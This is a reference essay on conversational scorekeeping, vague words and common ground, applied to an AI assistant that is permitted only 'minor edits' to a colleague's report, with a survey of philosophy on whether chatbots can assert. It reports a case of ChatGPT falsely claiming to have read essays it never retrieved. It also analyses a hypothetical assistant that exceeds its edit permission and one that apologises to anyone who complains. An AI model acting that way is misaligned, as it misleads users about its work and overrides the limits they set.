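# Who Keeps Score When One Party to a Conversation Is an AI System

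## Conversational score, accommodation and vague words

The conversational score is what the parties to a conversation are taking for granted at a given moment and how strictly they are applying vague words such as "tall", "soon" or "minor". The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a baseball game in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). Philosophers and linguists have developed it mainly for conversations between people. It fits conversations between a person and an AI system less well, but it matters in practice there because many AI systems now act on what users tell them. If a user lets an assistant make "minor edits" to a document, how much the assistant may change depends on how strictly the word "minor" applies.

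### Baseball and conversation

Lewis used "score" to mean seven numbers that describe the state of a baseball game at any stage, not just the runs: the visiting team's runs, the home team's runs, the half of the inning, the inning, and the current strikes, balls and outs. Play begins at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Some rules of the game specify how the players' actions change these numbers. Others specify what counts as correct play given the numbers. For example, a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the strike zone that the batter lets pass) but not after three.

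A conversation has a score in the same sense, though its components are not numbers. One component is the set of propositions that the parties presuppose. Another is a ranking of things by how prominent they are at the moment, so that "the cat" refers to the more prominent of two cats. What a person can acceptably say depends on the score. "Even George Lakoff could win" is acceptable only among people who presuppose that Lakoff is not a leading candidate. What people say also changes the score in a more or less regular way, and they often try to steer it. In a friendly discussion, everyone may try to add to what they all presuppose, whereas a debater tries to get an opponent to concede parts of the debater's case.

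Conversation differs from baseball in one respect, and most of Lewis's paper concerns that difference. A batter who goes to first base after only three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, the equivalent move usually succeeds because the score changes to permit it. Suppose someone says, out of the blue, "All Fred's children are asleep." The remark presupposes that Fred has children, and if the hearers were not presupposing this a moment ago, they are now. That is why it would be odd for the speaker to add "and Fred has children", since the first half of the sentence has already established it. The opposite order, "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep", sounds fine.

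Lewis called this accommodation. His rule for presuppositions is roughly that if a speaker says something acceptable only given presupposition P, and the parties do not yet presuppose P, then P becomes a presupposition at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. He then generalised the rule to other components of the score. When a remark is true or otherwise acceptable only if a component has a certain value, the component tends to take that value.

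The most important limit is that the change happens "provided that nobody objects", so a hearer can block it. In the teaching handout *Lewis on Scorekeeping*, the philosopher Ted Sider imagines a listener who answers the remark about Lakoff by pointing out that Lakoff leads in the latest polls. Lewis's own example is a pair of conspirators planning to steal plutonium. One of them says "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate", and the plan now includes a getaway car, unless the other suggests mopeds instead. Saying nothing counts as going along, so it is up to the hearer to notice that the score is about to change and object in time.

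Lewis added a further condition for permissions, which change only when the right person speaks. He imagined two people, a "master" and a "slave", who are both willing for the master to control the slave by what he says. A boundary separates what the slave may do from what he may not. When the master says that a course of action is permissible, the boundary moves, if necessary, to make the statement true. The same words from the slave don't move it, whereas anyone can make it a presupposition that Fred has children.

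### Common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose earlier work on presupposition was the model for Lewis's, has given the best-known account of what it is for people to take something for granted together. In *Common Ground* (2002), he defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. People can therefore have the same information without its being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know this, but it would be common ground between them only if she had emailed them jointly. People can also accept a proposition for the purpose of a conversation without believing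 it. Two guests at a party may keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" even though one of them knows that the man's glass holds mineral water, because a correction would only interrupt.

Stalnaker also explains how accommodation can work through ordinary reasoning. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister. Both can see that he has heard the remark, and he infers that Alice is taking the existence of a sister for granted. Since people generally know whether they have sisters, he comes to believe it too, and Alice could reasonably expect that he would. This explanation depends on Alice's authority about her own family. When a remark depends on how strictly to take a word, there may be no comparable fact on which the hearer can defer to the speaker.

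The linguist Gerald Gazdar complained that accommodation protects theories of presupposition from every counterexample, because whenever a sentence works well without its supposed presupposition already in place, the theorist can reply that the hearers accommodated. Stalnaker answers that he was only trying to explain what speakers take for granted when they use sentences, not to define which sentences presuppose what. The linguist Craige Roberts, in *Accommodation in a language game*, cites fieldwork across several languages that gives Gazdar's complaint some support. Pronouns and words like "too" need something already in place, but possessives such as "my cat" often do not, so "Fred's children" may not be a textbook presupposition. However the example is classified, hearers who let the remark pass go on to treat Fred as a father.

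Roberts also shows where accommodation fails. "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too" sounds odd if nobody has mentioned another diner. The hearer may be willing to cooperate but has no way of telling whom the speaker has in mind. To accommodate a remark, the hearer must be able to work out what change it requires.

Parties can also be wrong about their common ground. Stalnaker calls a context defective when they are not all presupposing the same things. Sometimes the defect shows at once, as when Alice asks the father of a baby girl, "How old is he?" It can also go unnoticed by everyone. People guard against this by checking as they go, which the psychologist Herbert Clark, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls grounding. They stop checking once they seem to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand.

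### Vague words and standards of precision

Counting Mary's siblings settles whether "Mary has 11 siblings" is true, but it may not settle whether "Mary has many siblings" is. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats words like "many" as having an open threshold. "Tall" means something like "whose height exceeds *t*", where the word's meaning doesn't fix *t*, whereas "taller than 173 cm" does fix it. A listener who learns that a woman is taller than 173 cm can rule out every height below that, while a listener who learns only that she is tall can't rule out any height but comes to think greater heights more likely than before.

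Vague words have borderline cases between the clear ones, where competent speakers disagree and the same speaker may waver. Often neither speaker is mistaken. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will draw the line for "old" in different places, and both uses are acceptable English. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that speakers cannot discover. Even if they are right, two people who draw the line differently cannot use that boundary to settle their disagreement.

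In Lewis's account, the line between bald and not bald can reasonably be drawn anywhere within a range. If Fred is balding, "Fred is bald" is true for some of these places and false for others. Speakers treat a sentence as simply true when it is "true enough", Lewis's phrase for true over a large enough part of the range. How much of the range is enough varies between conversations and can change during one, so Lewis counted the standards of precision as part of the score.

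His illustration is "France is hexagonal", which he took from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. It will do for many purposes and fails for many others. Suppose that someone says "Italy is boot-shaped" and gets away with it. The remark requires low standards, so the standards fall if they were not low already, and "France is hexagonal" is then true enough as well. Now suppose that a speaker denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences between the coastline and a boot. The denial requires high standards, and under those France is far from hexagonal. In neither case did anyone mention France. (Lewis thought that standards rise more easily than they fall.)

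A change of this sort does not make earlier statements false. Lewis compares it to the time of day. Someone who said at nine that it was morning was not wrong just because it is afternoon by three. Likewise, a denial made under the new standards does not contradict an earlier "France is hexagonal" made under the old ones, because each has to be judged by the score when it was made. So two people who have lost track of the score can disagree about whether a statement was true, or whether an action was allowed, while agreeing on every other fact.

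A vague standard is the point on a scale at which a vague word starts or stops applying in a given conversation. The scale is height for "tall" and might be the number of words changed for "minor edit".

### The parts of a chat system

It is less obvious what a party to a conversation consists of when that party is an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that existing definitions often don't clearly distinguish a "model" from a "system". They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted. They define a system as the model together with other components, including an interface through which text goes in and comes out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus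 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

The distinction already matters in court. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court found the developers of a chat application guilty of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components of their system had drawn out the behaviour.

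Different companies are often responsible for different parts of an AI system. The developer trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The deployer builds a product on the model and writes the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and contains instructions for how the model should behave. Users often cannot read it. Anthropic, which is both developer and deployer of the programming tool Claude Code, describes the system prompt in the tool's documentation as "Always loaded first. You never see it."

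The system prompt and the conversation share the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's largest context windows hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to its *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. At each turn the application sends the model the whole window again. If the window is nearly full, the application can have the model summarise the conversation and replace the original with the summary.

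Many products add a stored memory. For example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the assistant saves a note of it. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the application places the note in the context window before the user types anything.

So an assistant's reading of a word like "minor" can come from several sources. It may reflect how people used the word in the training text, or how the AI developer later shaped the model's behaviour. It may also depend on a line in the system prompt, a note from last week, or something the user said two messages ago. The user wrote only part of this and may have seen little of the rest.

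### Twenty words or a hundred

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to go over a colleague's report. The assistant can change the file, but the user permits only "minor edits". Neither of them mentions a number, but the user means about 20 changed words and the assistant treats anything up to 100 as minor.

"Minor edit" is a boundary term here, a vague expression that limits what one party may do with something that belongs to another. A disagreement over "minor" matters more than one over whether France is really hexagonal, because the assistant may rewrite passages that the user never meant it to change. The report also belongs to a colleague who has taken no part in the conversation.

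Changing ten words would be minor by both standards, and changing 300 would be minor by neither. But if the assistant changes 60 words, it stays within the permission it thinks it has and goes well beyond what the user thinks they allowed. The ancient paradox of the heap makes it hard to say where the assistant should have stopped, since one more changed word never seems to turn a minor edit into a major one. Counting words is also a simplification. Égré notes that many vague words involve several features at once and leave open how to weigh them. "Minor" is surely one of these words, since deleting a single "not" from the report's conclusion changes only one word but reverses the finding.

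Both standards for "minor" are defensible, so the assistant has not necessarily misunderstood English. The user and the assistant would both accept the sentence "The assistant may make minor edits." If an assistant can be party to common ground at all, this context is defective, but the defect is hidden because neither side has yet heard anything to object to.

Lewis's rule for permissions treats the user as the one entitled to grant them, but the user's words, "minor edits", are consistent with a limit of 20 and with a limit of 100. Lewis acknowledged that his rule requires the boundary to move so that the master's statement is true, without determining exactly where the boundary ends up. The user had a number in mind but did not say it, and the assistant's number came from somewhere in its training or its context window. The rule leaves open whose sense of "minor" is in force and what makes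 it so.

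## Which record counts as the score

Whether 60 changed words count as minor edits depends on what the score was when the assistant edited the file. To know that, we need to know what makes something the score, a question Lewis raised about baseball before he turned to conversation.

### The rules, the scoreboard and a middle way

In baseball, the rules alone could determine the score. The current score is the result of applying them to the opening score and everything the players have done since. Lewis calls these rules constitutive because together they amount to a definition of the score. There are two outs if the players have done what it takes to make two outs, even if nobody was counting or every scoreboard in the ground shows one.

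Alternatively, the score could be whatever a particular scoreboard shows. Lewis lists several that might have this authority: the visible one, the one in the head umpire's mind, or the ones in many people's minds, to the extent that they agree. The authoritative scoreboard cannot be wrong. If it is the umpire's, and he counts four balls when the pitcher has thrown only three, then there are four balls. Someone may deserve blame for how the score came about, but it is still the score. On this account, the rules only describe how play usually changes the scoreboard.

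Lewis thought both accounts could work for baseball and did not choose between them. An umpire's job may be less mechanical than either account suggests. When Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court compared judges to umpires, critics objected that judges don't simply report clear-cut truths. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), a law article, argues that umpires don't either, because their calls also depend on shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play.

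Lewis saw difficulties with both accounts when applied to conversation. The rules for how remarks change the score are probably seriously incomplete, so several different scores may fit the same history. The scoreboards are in the speakers' heads, and it is hard to specify which mental states they consist of without a circular definition. He therefore suggested a middle way, which assumes that the speakers have some mental representations that respond to the conversation as the score should under the rules. Whatever best fits that description is the scoreboard, and the score is whatever it registers. The rules then need only be good enough to identify the scoreboard, and the score can sometimes change in ways that break them.

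None of this settles the case of the 60 words. If the rules decide, the history contains a permission for "minor edits" and no number, so 60 could go either way. If a scoreboard decides, everything depends on whose it is, and the part on which the user's and the assistant's agree doesn't cover 60 at all. The middle way speaks of the parties' scoreboards together and gives no instruction for when they differ. (It also needs both parties to have suitable mental states, and whether a model has any is disputed.)

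Lewis suggests that if the master says some actions of a certain kind are permissible when none of them was before, perhaps the ones that were closest to being permissible become so. The smallest edits are presumably the closest, so on this suggestion the boundary moves only a little, which favors the user's reading. But Lewis adds that this would require further rules for which actions count as closer, and he doesn't supply them.

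### Hart's scorer

If the authoritative scoreboard is in the umpire's head, nobody can accuse the umpire of getting the score wrong. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected a similar view of judges, that the law is only what the courts say it is. *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998), a conference paper on court rulings, explains his comparison with games. A scorer's rulings are final in that the players have to abide by them, but the scorer also has a duty to apply the game's scoring rule as well as possible. A player can appeal to that rule to criticise a ruling while still accepting it for the purposes of the game.

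Hart contrasted the ordinary game with one he called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply. He thought people might enjoy it if the scorer were somewhat consistent, but it would be a different game. Both games might produce the same scores, but a player could say that a score was a mistake only in the ordinary game.

A ruling can be final without being correct, though the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher John Searle held that an umpire who says "You are out" both reports that the player is out and makes it so. The legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter saw a problem with applying this to courts. If a guilty verdict makes the defendant guilty, then a guilty verdict against an innocent person would be true. *Final But Not Infallible* argues that a verdict ends the discussion between the parties and begins another between the judge and the parties,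 in which the judge has to defend the verdict as correct. A party who is not convinced can appeal.

An assistant with access to the file resembles Hart's scorer because it has to apply the word "minor" before anyone else can comment. Its decision may not be final, since the user can often undo the changes. The important question is whether the assistant can be wrong about what is minor. If it can, a user who finds 60 changed words can say that it misapplied the word and ask it to justify the changes. If minor edits are simply whatever the assistant treats as minor, the user has no ground for complaint and the permission never contained a limit. That would be true even if the assistant always stopped at 100 words, because this would only make its discretion more predictable.

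Anyone who gives a vague instruction hands over some discretion. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* argues that law in a large group has to work mainly through general standards, not through separate directions to each person. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, recalls two handicaps Hart saw in making such standards. The people who make them don't know all the facts that will come up, and they haven't fully decided what they want. The user who asks for minor edits has both handicaps, because they may not know how many mistakes the report contains and may not have thought about what should happen to a clumsy paragraph.

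The assistant's discretion depends on how the user words the permission. Shiner discusses a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew with a military example. A lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol gives the sergeant weak discretion, because the sergeant has to judge who is most experienced but the lieutenant has set the standard. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant may choose freely, which is strong discretion. Permission to make "minor edits" gives the assistant weak discretion. It has to judge which edits are minor, and reasonable people may disagree with the result, but the user has set the limit. "Edit it however you like" would give it strong discretion.

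### When two speakers push the standard apart

Hart's scorer is not one of the players. Most conversations have no such scorer, so the speakers have to keep score together. In *Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2004), the philosopher Keith DeRose considered what happens when speakers using the word "know" try to change the score in conflicting ways. DeRose is a contextualist, meaning he thinks the amount of evidence a person needs to "know" something varies between conversations, much as the height a person needs to be "tall" does.

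In *Keeping the Conversational Score*, Gottschling (2004) sets out the options with a case at Heathrow airport. Two people are seeing off a friend, who phoned the airline half an hour ago and was told that the nine o'clock plane to Chicago would leave on time. One of them says the friend doesn't know this, because the airline may have changed the schedule since. The other says airlines don't change schedules in half an hour, so the friend does know. Neither gives way. Each seems right by their own standard, yet they also seem to contradict each other, and it is hard to find an account of the score that fits both impressions.

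The same options are available for "minor". Suppose the user tells the assistant that its changes were not minor edits, and the assistant replies that they were. The options give these verdicts on the assistant's claim, depending on how many words it changed:

| What fixes the score | Ten words changed | 60 words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's own scoreboard | True by both | False by the user's, true by the assistant's |
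| The stricter party | True | False |
| The looser party | True | True |
| A balance between the two | True | Depends where the limit settles |
| An outside arbiter | As the arbiter decides | As the arbiter decides |
| Nothing, because the standards are too far apart | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Both parties' standards together (the "gap view") | True | Neither true nor false |

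DeRose objected that separate scoreboards leave two people with nothing to disagree about, since each is reporting their own standard. But if one party sets the score, the other is judged by a standard they never accepted. DeRose found some appeal in a veto, which keeps a standard where it is if either party refuses to move it. Gottschling points out that the veto belongs to whoever resists a change, whether that is the stricter party or the looser one. A veto is of little use to the user and the assistant, because it protects a standard already in force and they never had one in common.

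An arbiter would at least produce an answer. *Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023), a blog post that summarises the paper, calls this "binding arbitration" and assumes that the arbiter would be neutral. In a dispute with an AI system, the company that runs the system may be the only outsider with a full record, and it has an interest in the result. The post also points out that Lewis uses "scoreboard" for something in each speaker's head, so scoreboards may disagree, whereas DeRose's scoreboard is by definition the one that gives the right score.

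DeRose chose the gap view, on which a disputed claim is true if it meets both parties' standards, false if it meets neither, and without a truth value if it meets only one. For "minor", this gives sensible verdicts at the extremes and leaves a gap only for cases between the parties' limits. Gottschling doubts that it improves much on the view that there is no score. The two views differ over cases on which the parties' standards agree, but in the dispute they were supposed to explain, neither speaker's claim is true or false on either view.

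MacFarlane (2014) makes two further objections in *Assessment Sensitivity*. The gap view applies only when both parties think they are in the same conversation, so it doesn't cover someone who reads or hears the other's words months later and disagrees with them. It also doesn't explain why people keep arguing once it is clear that neither will give in, since by then, on DeRose's account, neither is saying anything true. The objection about later readers matters for the colleague's report, because the colleague may open the file months afterwards, read that the assistant made "minor edits", and disagree without ever having been in the chat.

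"Minor", however, may be an easier word than "know". MacFarlane observes that speakers can usually explain what they meant by a word like "tall". If Joe says that Chiara is tall, meaning for a fifth-grader, and Sarah says that she isn't, meaning for an American woman, they can explain this and neither has to take anything back. He thinks people don't defend claims to knowledge in this way. McKenna (2015), in *Epistemic Contextualism Defended*, disagrees and offers dialogues in which a speaker, when challenged, replies that they only meant they know "by any reasonable standard". McKenna says such a dispute can also end when both speakers accept one side's standard, either because the other speaker takes the challenge seriously or because the challenger drops it.

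Whoever is right about "know", "minor" surely works like "tall". The user can say "I meant minor for a report that somebody has already proofread", and the assistant can say that it meant minor for a first draft. Separate scoreboards then naturally describe what each of them meant, and neither need have said anything false. But the assistant either had permission to change those 60 words or did not, and they still disagree about which, even if both used the word sensibly.

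The gap view doesn't settle the question either, because an assistant can't act on "neither true nor false". It has to treat the gap as either permission or a lack of permission. The second seems better, because the report belongs to someone else and an assistant that stops early can still ask to do more.

### What later turns can settle

Under Lewis's rule, the score changes to suit a remark provided that nobody objects. Because objections come after the remark, Ball (2018) concludes in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* that what a speaker said depends partly on what happens next. He also thinks that the hearer's first reaction is not decisive. In his example, Castorp says that Hamburg is flat, and Settembrini objects that it has many small hills. In one version, Castorp admits that he was wrong. In the other, he answers that a few small hills don't matter and that cycling there is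 easy, and Settembrini gives way.

Hamburg has the same hills in both versions, but Ball holds that Castorp's original remark was false in the version where he concedes and true in the version where Settembrini does. For Ball, whether the remark was true depends on the considered judgement of all the parties once they have talked it through. This need not conflict with Lewis's view that we should judge a statement by the score when the speaker made it, because Ball claims that later events help determine what the score was at that time.

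Ball's main argument is based on the reasons people give in a dispute like this one. If a city is easy to cycle in, that is a good reason to think it is flat, but an odd reason to use the word "flat" in a certain way. This counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that the dispute is really about how to use the word. On Ball's account, the arguments that the parties end up accepting were good all along, because the meaning that makes them good was the word's meaning from the start.

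Suppose the user complains about the 60 changed words and the assistant agrees that it went too far. On Ball's account, the edits were never minor, and the assistant exceeded its permission when it made them. If the assistant instead explains that it corrected only spelling and punctuation, and the user accepts this, the edits were minor from the start. Ball's model covers only disputes that end in agreement, so the problem DeRose was trying to solve remains when the user and the assistant never agree.

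On this view, the last speaker wins the argument only if the other party accepts what they said. But Ball allows acceptance to be tacit, which could favour the assistant. A chat assistant normally replies to every message, so it usually has the last turn, and a user who has had enough closes the window without replying. If that silence counted as acceptance, the assistant's final description of its edits would tend to stand. It shouldn't count when the user hasn't looked at the file, because they have made no considered judgement about the changes. Likewise, if the assistant would agree with and apologise to any user who complained, its apology is poor evidence that the edits were too large.

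Ball's account also gives an assistant little help in deciding whether to change the sixtieth word, because the assistant has to decide before the discussion that would settle whether the change is allowed.

### Four records of one chat

An actual chat leaves several records, which may differ. Suppose the deployer tells the assistant in the system prompt to count up to 100 changed words as a minor edit. The user, who cannot see this instruction, asks for minor edits and adds that the colleague is attached to her wording. The user and the assistant then work on other things for so long that the application replaces the early messages in the context window with a summary, which includes the permission for minor edits but omits the remark about the colleague. Later, the assistant changes 60 words. The screen still shows the whole exchange, and the provider (the company that runs the service)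 has logged all of the model's inputs and outputs.

| | Transcript on screen | Context window at the time of the edit | Provider's log | User's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minor edits" | Yes | Yes, in the summary | Yes | Yes |
| The deployer's limit of 100 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The remark about the colleague | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| The user's limit of about 20 | No | No | No | Yes |

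The log is the most complete of the written records, but it doesn't contain the user's limit. A log or a transcript preserves what the parties did, and someone still has to work out the score from it. It also shows any standard that a party has put into words. Here only the deployer has done so, in a place where the user could not read it.

If the rules decide the score, the best record is the one that best preserves the history. That seems to be the log, but not everything in the log is a move in the conversation. Accommodation depends on the other party having a chance to object, and the user had no chance to object to the hidden limit of 100. Without the hidden material, the log is much the same as the transcript. Both contain the remark about the colleague, which supports a strict reading of "minor" even though the remark was no longer in the context window when the assistant made the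 changes.

If an authoritative scoreboard decides the score, the transcript is the nearest thing to a physical scoreboard, since the user and anyone looking over the user's shoulder can read it. But it doesn't settle whether 60 changes are too many to be minor. The context window is closer to the umpire's head, because the assistant's decision depends on what is in it. If the window were authoritative, the 60 changes would be minor by definition, and the user would unknowingly be playing Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", under a limit that the deployer chose. Hart's distinction suggests a more modest role for the window, which is to help explain what the assistant did. The user can still say that the assistant was wrong.

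Lewis's middle way favours the user's memory, which is the only mental record of the four and responds to the conversation in roughly the right way. If the assistant had asked whether it could rework a paragraph and the user had said yes, the user would have thought more was allowed, while the deployer's line would have stayed at 100 whatever they said. However, nobody else can inspect the user's memory, and a user annoyed by the result may sincerely remember having meant something stricter.

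The gap view requires both parties' standards, so it has to draw on the user's memory and on whatever the context window shows about the assistant's standards. An arbiter would have to rely mainly on the log, along with the user's word about what they meant. On Ball's account, a record that stops at the edit can't be enough, because the complaint and the reply help fix the standard. The transcript and the log can both include these if the user complains in the same chat, but neither will include a complaint made to the colleague instead.

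## Whether an AI system can keep score

Stalnaker defines common ground in terms of what the parties accept and believe. If the assistant accepts and believes nothing, it has no common ground with the user, and it is hard to see how they could share a standard for "minor". Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* presents the problem as a clash between two claims. The first is that a language model calculates likely continuations of a text, and that design gives no good reason to credit it with beliefs or intentions. The second is that people hold sensible conversations with systems built on such models, even though the usual theories explain sensible conversation by the speakers' beliefs and intentions.

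The problem also affects what the user can do. When a chatbot asked Connolly about a film, Connolly answered, "I was delighted when the credits started rolling", and the chatbot replied as if it had grasped that Connolly disliked the film. But on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory, a speaker implies something in this indirect way only if the hearer can suppose that the speaker believes it. If the chatbot can't suppose anything, Connolly implied nothing, and no user can hint to it. For example, mentioning that the colleague is attached to her wording would not count as a hint to leave her phrasing alone.

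In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about what these models can do to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Answers to Connolly's problem differ in the same way, mainly over what mental states a party needs to take part in a conversation.

### The user as the only scorekeeper

Perhaps only the user keeps score, like someone taking notes while using a calculator. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen) argues that models cannot learn causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that models therefore cannot assert or promise anything.

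Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses ethics to assess whether chatbots can make assertions. To assert something, in Almotahari's sense, is to invite the hearer to update the common ground, and in good cases the speaker does so out of a concern to get things right for the hearer. Almotahari calls this concern discursive respect, a disposition to give the other party's conversational goal its proper weight and act accordingly. In a cooperative activity, a party who receives such respect and doesn't return it is free riding, so if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe it to them. Someone who walks away from a person in mid-sentence owes an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes the tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that chatbots lack discursive respect, are not cooperative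 speakers and cannot make assertions.

This argument is compatible with people learning from a chatbot, perhaps as they learn the time from a clock, and with models having beliefs. Its weak point is the inference that chatbots lack respect for users because users owe them none. Almotahari suggests that users owe a chatbot nothing because slights cannot harm it. But a system that cannot be harmed might still give the user's goal its full weight. Almotahari would reply that this isn't respect, since anything that plays the role of respect creates a duty to return it. A user who wants minor edits may not need respect in that sense, though. They need the assistant's choices to follow their goal, which an assistant can do or fail to do whether or not anyone owes it courtesy.

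If the user is the only scorekeeper, the user's 20 is the only standard in the dispute over the 60 words, and the assistant's 100 is a fact about a tool, like the setting of a thermostat. But if the assistant's words are meaningless, the user cannot say that its report is false when it claims to have made "only minor edits".

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make this objection using a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. ChatGPT praised her essays without having retrieved them and, when she asked, insisted that it was reading "every word". Anyone who calls that claim false is giving its words their ordinary meaning.

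### A score in make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but denies that its users must be confused. Mallory borrows the idea of a prop from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Children who play with a doll imagine that it is a baby, and the doll doesn't have to intend anything for the game to work. In Mallory's view, users likewise treat the text on the screen as a prop and imagine that a character is speaking to them.

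Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had believed she was talking to an artificial person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely typing about private matters and playing along, as a theatregoer may cry at a character's death.

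A game of this kind can also teach the players something about the world. In Walton's example, a speaker says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and hearers learn where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot. In Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri says nothing, but hearers can drop the pretence and still learn when the film is on. On one account that Mallory mentions, a fiction has its own common ground, and people export claims from it into the official common ground.

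Exporting a claim from the make-believe works well for the film because the cinema's schedule settles when it starts. It works less well for "I made only minor edits". Once the user stops pretending that somebody applied "minor" by some standard, the claim needs a standard from elsewhere, and the user has only their own. So make-believe gives the assistant a part in the conversation but no role in deciding what counts as "minor" in the real file. It also requires the user to know that they are pretending. Mallory concedes that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, believing it to be a person, is simply mistaken.

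### A company that speaks through the system

A bank's form letter means something even if nobody at the bank has heard of the customer, and the natural explanation is that the bank speaks through the letter. Several philosophers, including Philip Nickel, have extended this idea to machines that generate speech. If the idea is right, the user shares a score with a company, which can at least make commitments.

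Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for simple cases. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has a contract with Amazon, and if socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr thinks the account fails for most of what a more advanced chatbot would say. A future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home might say that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agree to turn on the oven at six and then not do it. Amazon would not have chosen those words or been able to predict them, and it could reply that the device is still learning. Stone and Stojnić raise a similar difficulty. When ChatGPT referred to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided what the phrase should refer to.

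Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap. Speakers are responsible to their hearers for the truth of their assertions and for keeping their promises. Conversations depend on this because unchallenged assertions become common ground. With a chatbot, nobody seems able to bear this responsibility. Löhr sees two options and prefers the first, which is to broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots. The second is to conclude that chatbots don't speak at all, which would leave people with no words for what they do.

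The objection to the company's role is weaker for vague permissions than for remarks about the weather. A company cannot foresee every edit, but it can foresee that users will ask for "minor" ones, and it can have the assistant ask what they mean. A deployer that writes a 100-word limit into the system prompt has chosen the standard itself and should not be surprised by an edit that changes 60 words. So the company may well keep this part of the score, but it doesn't keep the rest, because nobody there need know that the colleague is attached to her wording.

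### A score kept by function

The least demanding answer is that a system keeps score if its replies depend on the conversation's history in the way a score requires. This is close to how Lewis identified the scoreboards in people's heads. Connolly discusses versions in which chatbots do something functionally like believing, or have objectives where people have intentions.

Stone and Stojnić give a reason to think that conversation needs no more than this, even between people. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip, has said something false about rats, because the words keep their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker intended. Stone and Stojnić think context works the same way. Following Lewis, they treat it as a running record that the rules of the language update word by word.

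Stone and Stojnić's evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Common sense suggests that "her" means Thatcher, but people hear the speaker as mistakenly calling Reagan "her". When two clauses are parallel, an object pronoun in the second refers to the object of the first, even if the speaker explains that they meant someone else. If rules can override intentions in this way, a party without intentions can still produce sentences that update the score. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess. Strictly, this shows that a conversation with a chatbot can have a score, not that the chatbot keeps track of it.

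Linguistic rules probably cannot settle what "minor" means as fully as they settle who "her" refers to, although Stone and Stojnić say that such rules also govern the negotiation of vague standards. A rule selects one of the two candidates for "her", but no rule of English sets the standard for "minor" at 20 words rather than 100.

Their view may also weaken the user's complaint. In one of their examples, a doctor points at a room and says that the patient should have her medication in two hours, unaware that another patient has moved in and that his watch has stopped. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time can still claim to have followed the instruction, because what the doctor said differed from what he had in mind. By the same reasoning, the assistant that changed 60 words may have followed the user's instruction, since the limit of 20 was only in the user's mind.

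### Evidence on tracking

Researchers can test how well a system tracks a conversation. An early attempt was a scorekeeping game in *clembench* (2023), a set of five dialogue games for language models by Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues. The model might play a customer who knows the details of a trip and reveals them as a travel agent asks. Between turns, the tester asks the model whether the agent already knows particular details, and the model should say yes only to those it has revealed. The models tested are now long out of date. Across the five games, the newer ones generally did better, but even the best had plenty of room to improve.

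Other evidence is less direct. Connolly cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT matched people on ten of twelve psycholinguistic tasks and interpreted a word partly based on who it was talking to. Stone and Stojnić cite work up to 2025 that leaves it in dispute whether models track what people believe or rely on shallow cues, especially over repeated conversations with the same user.

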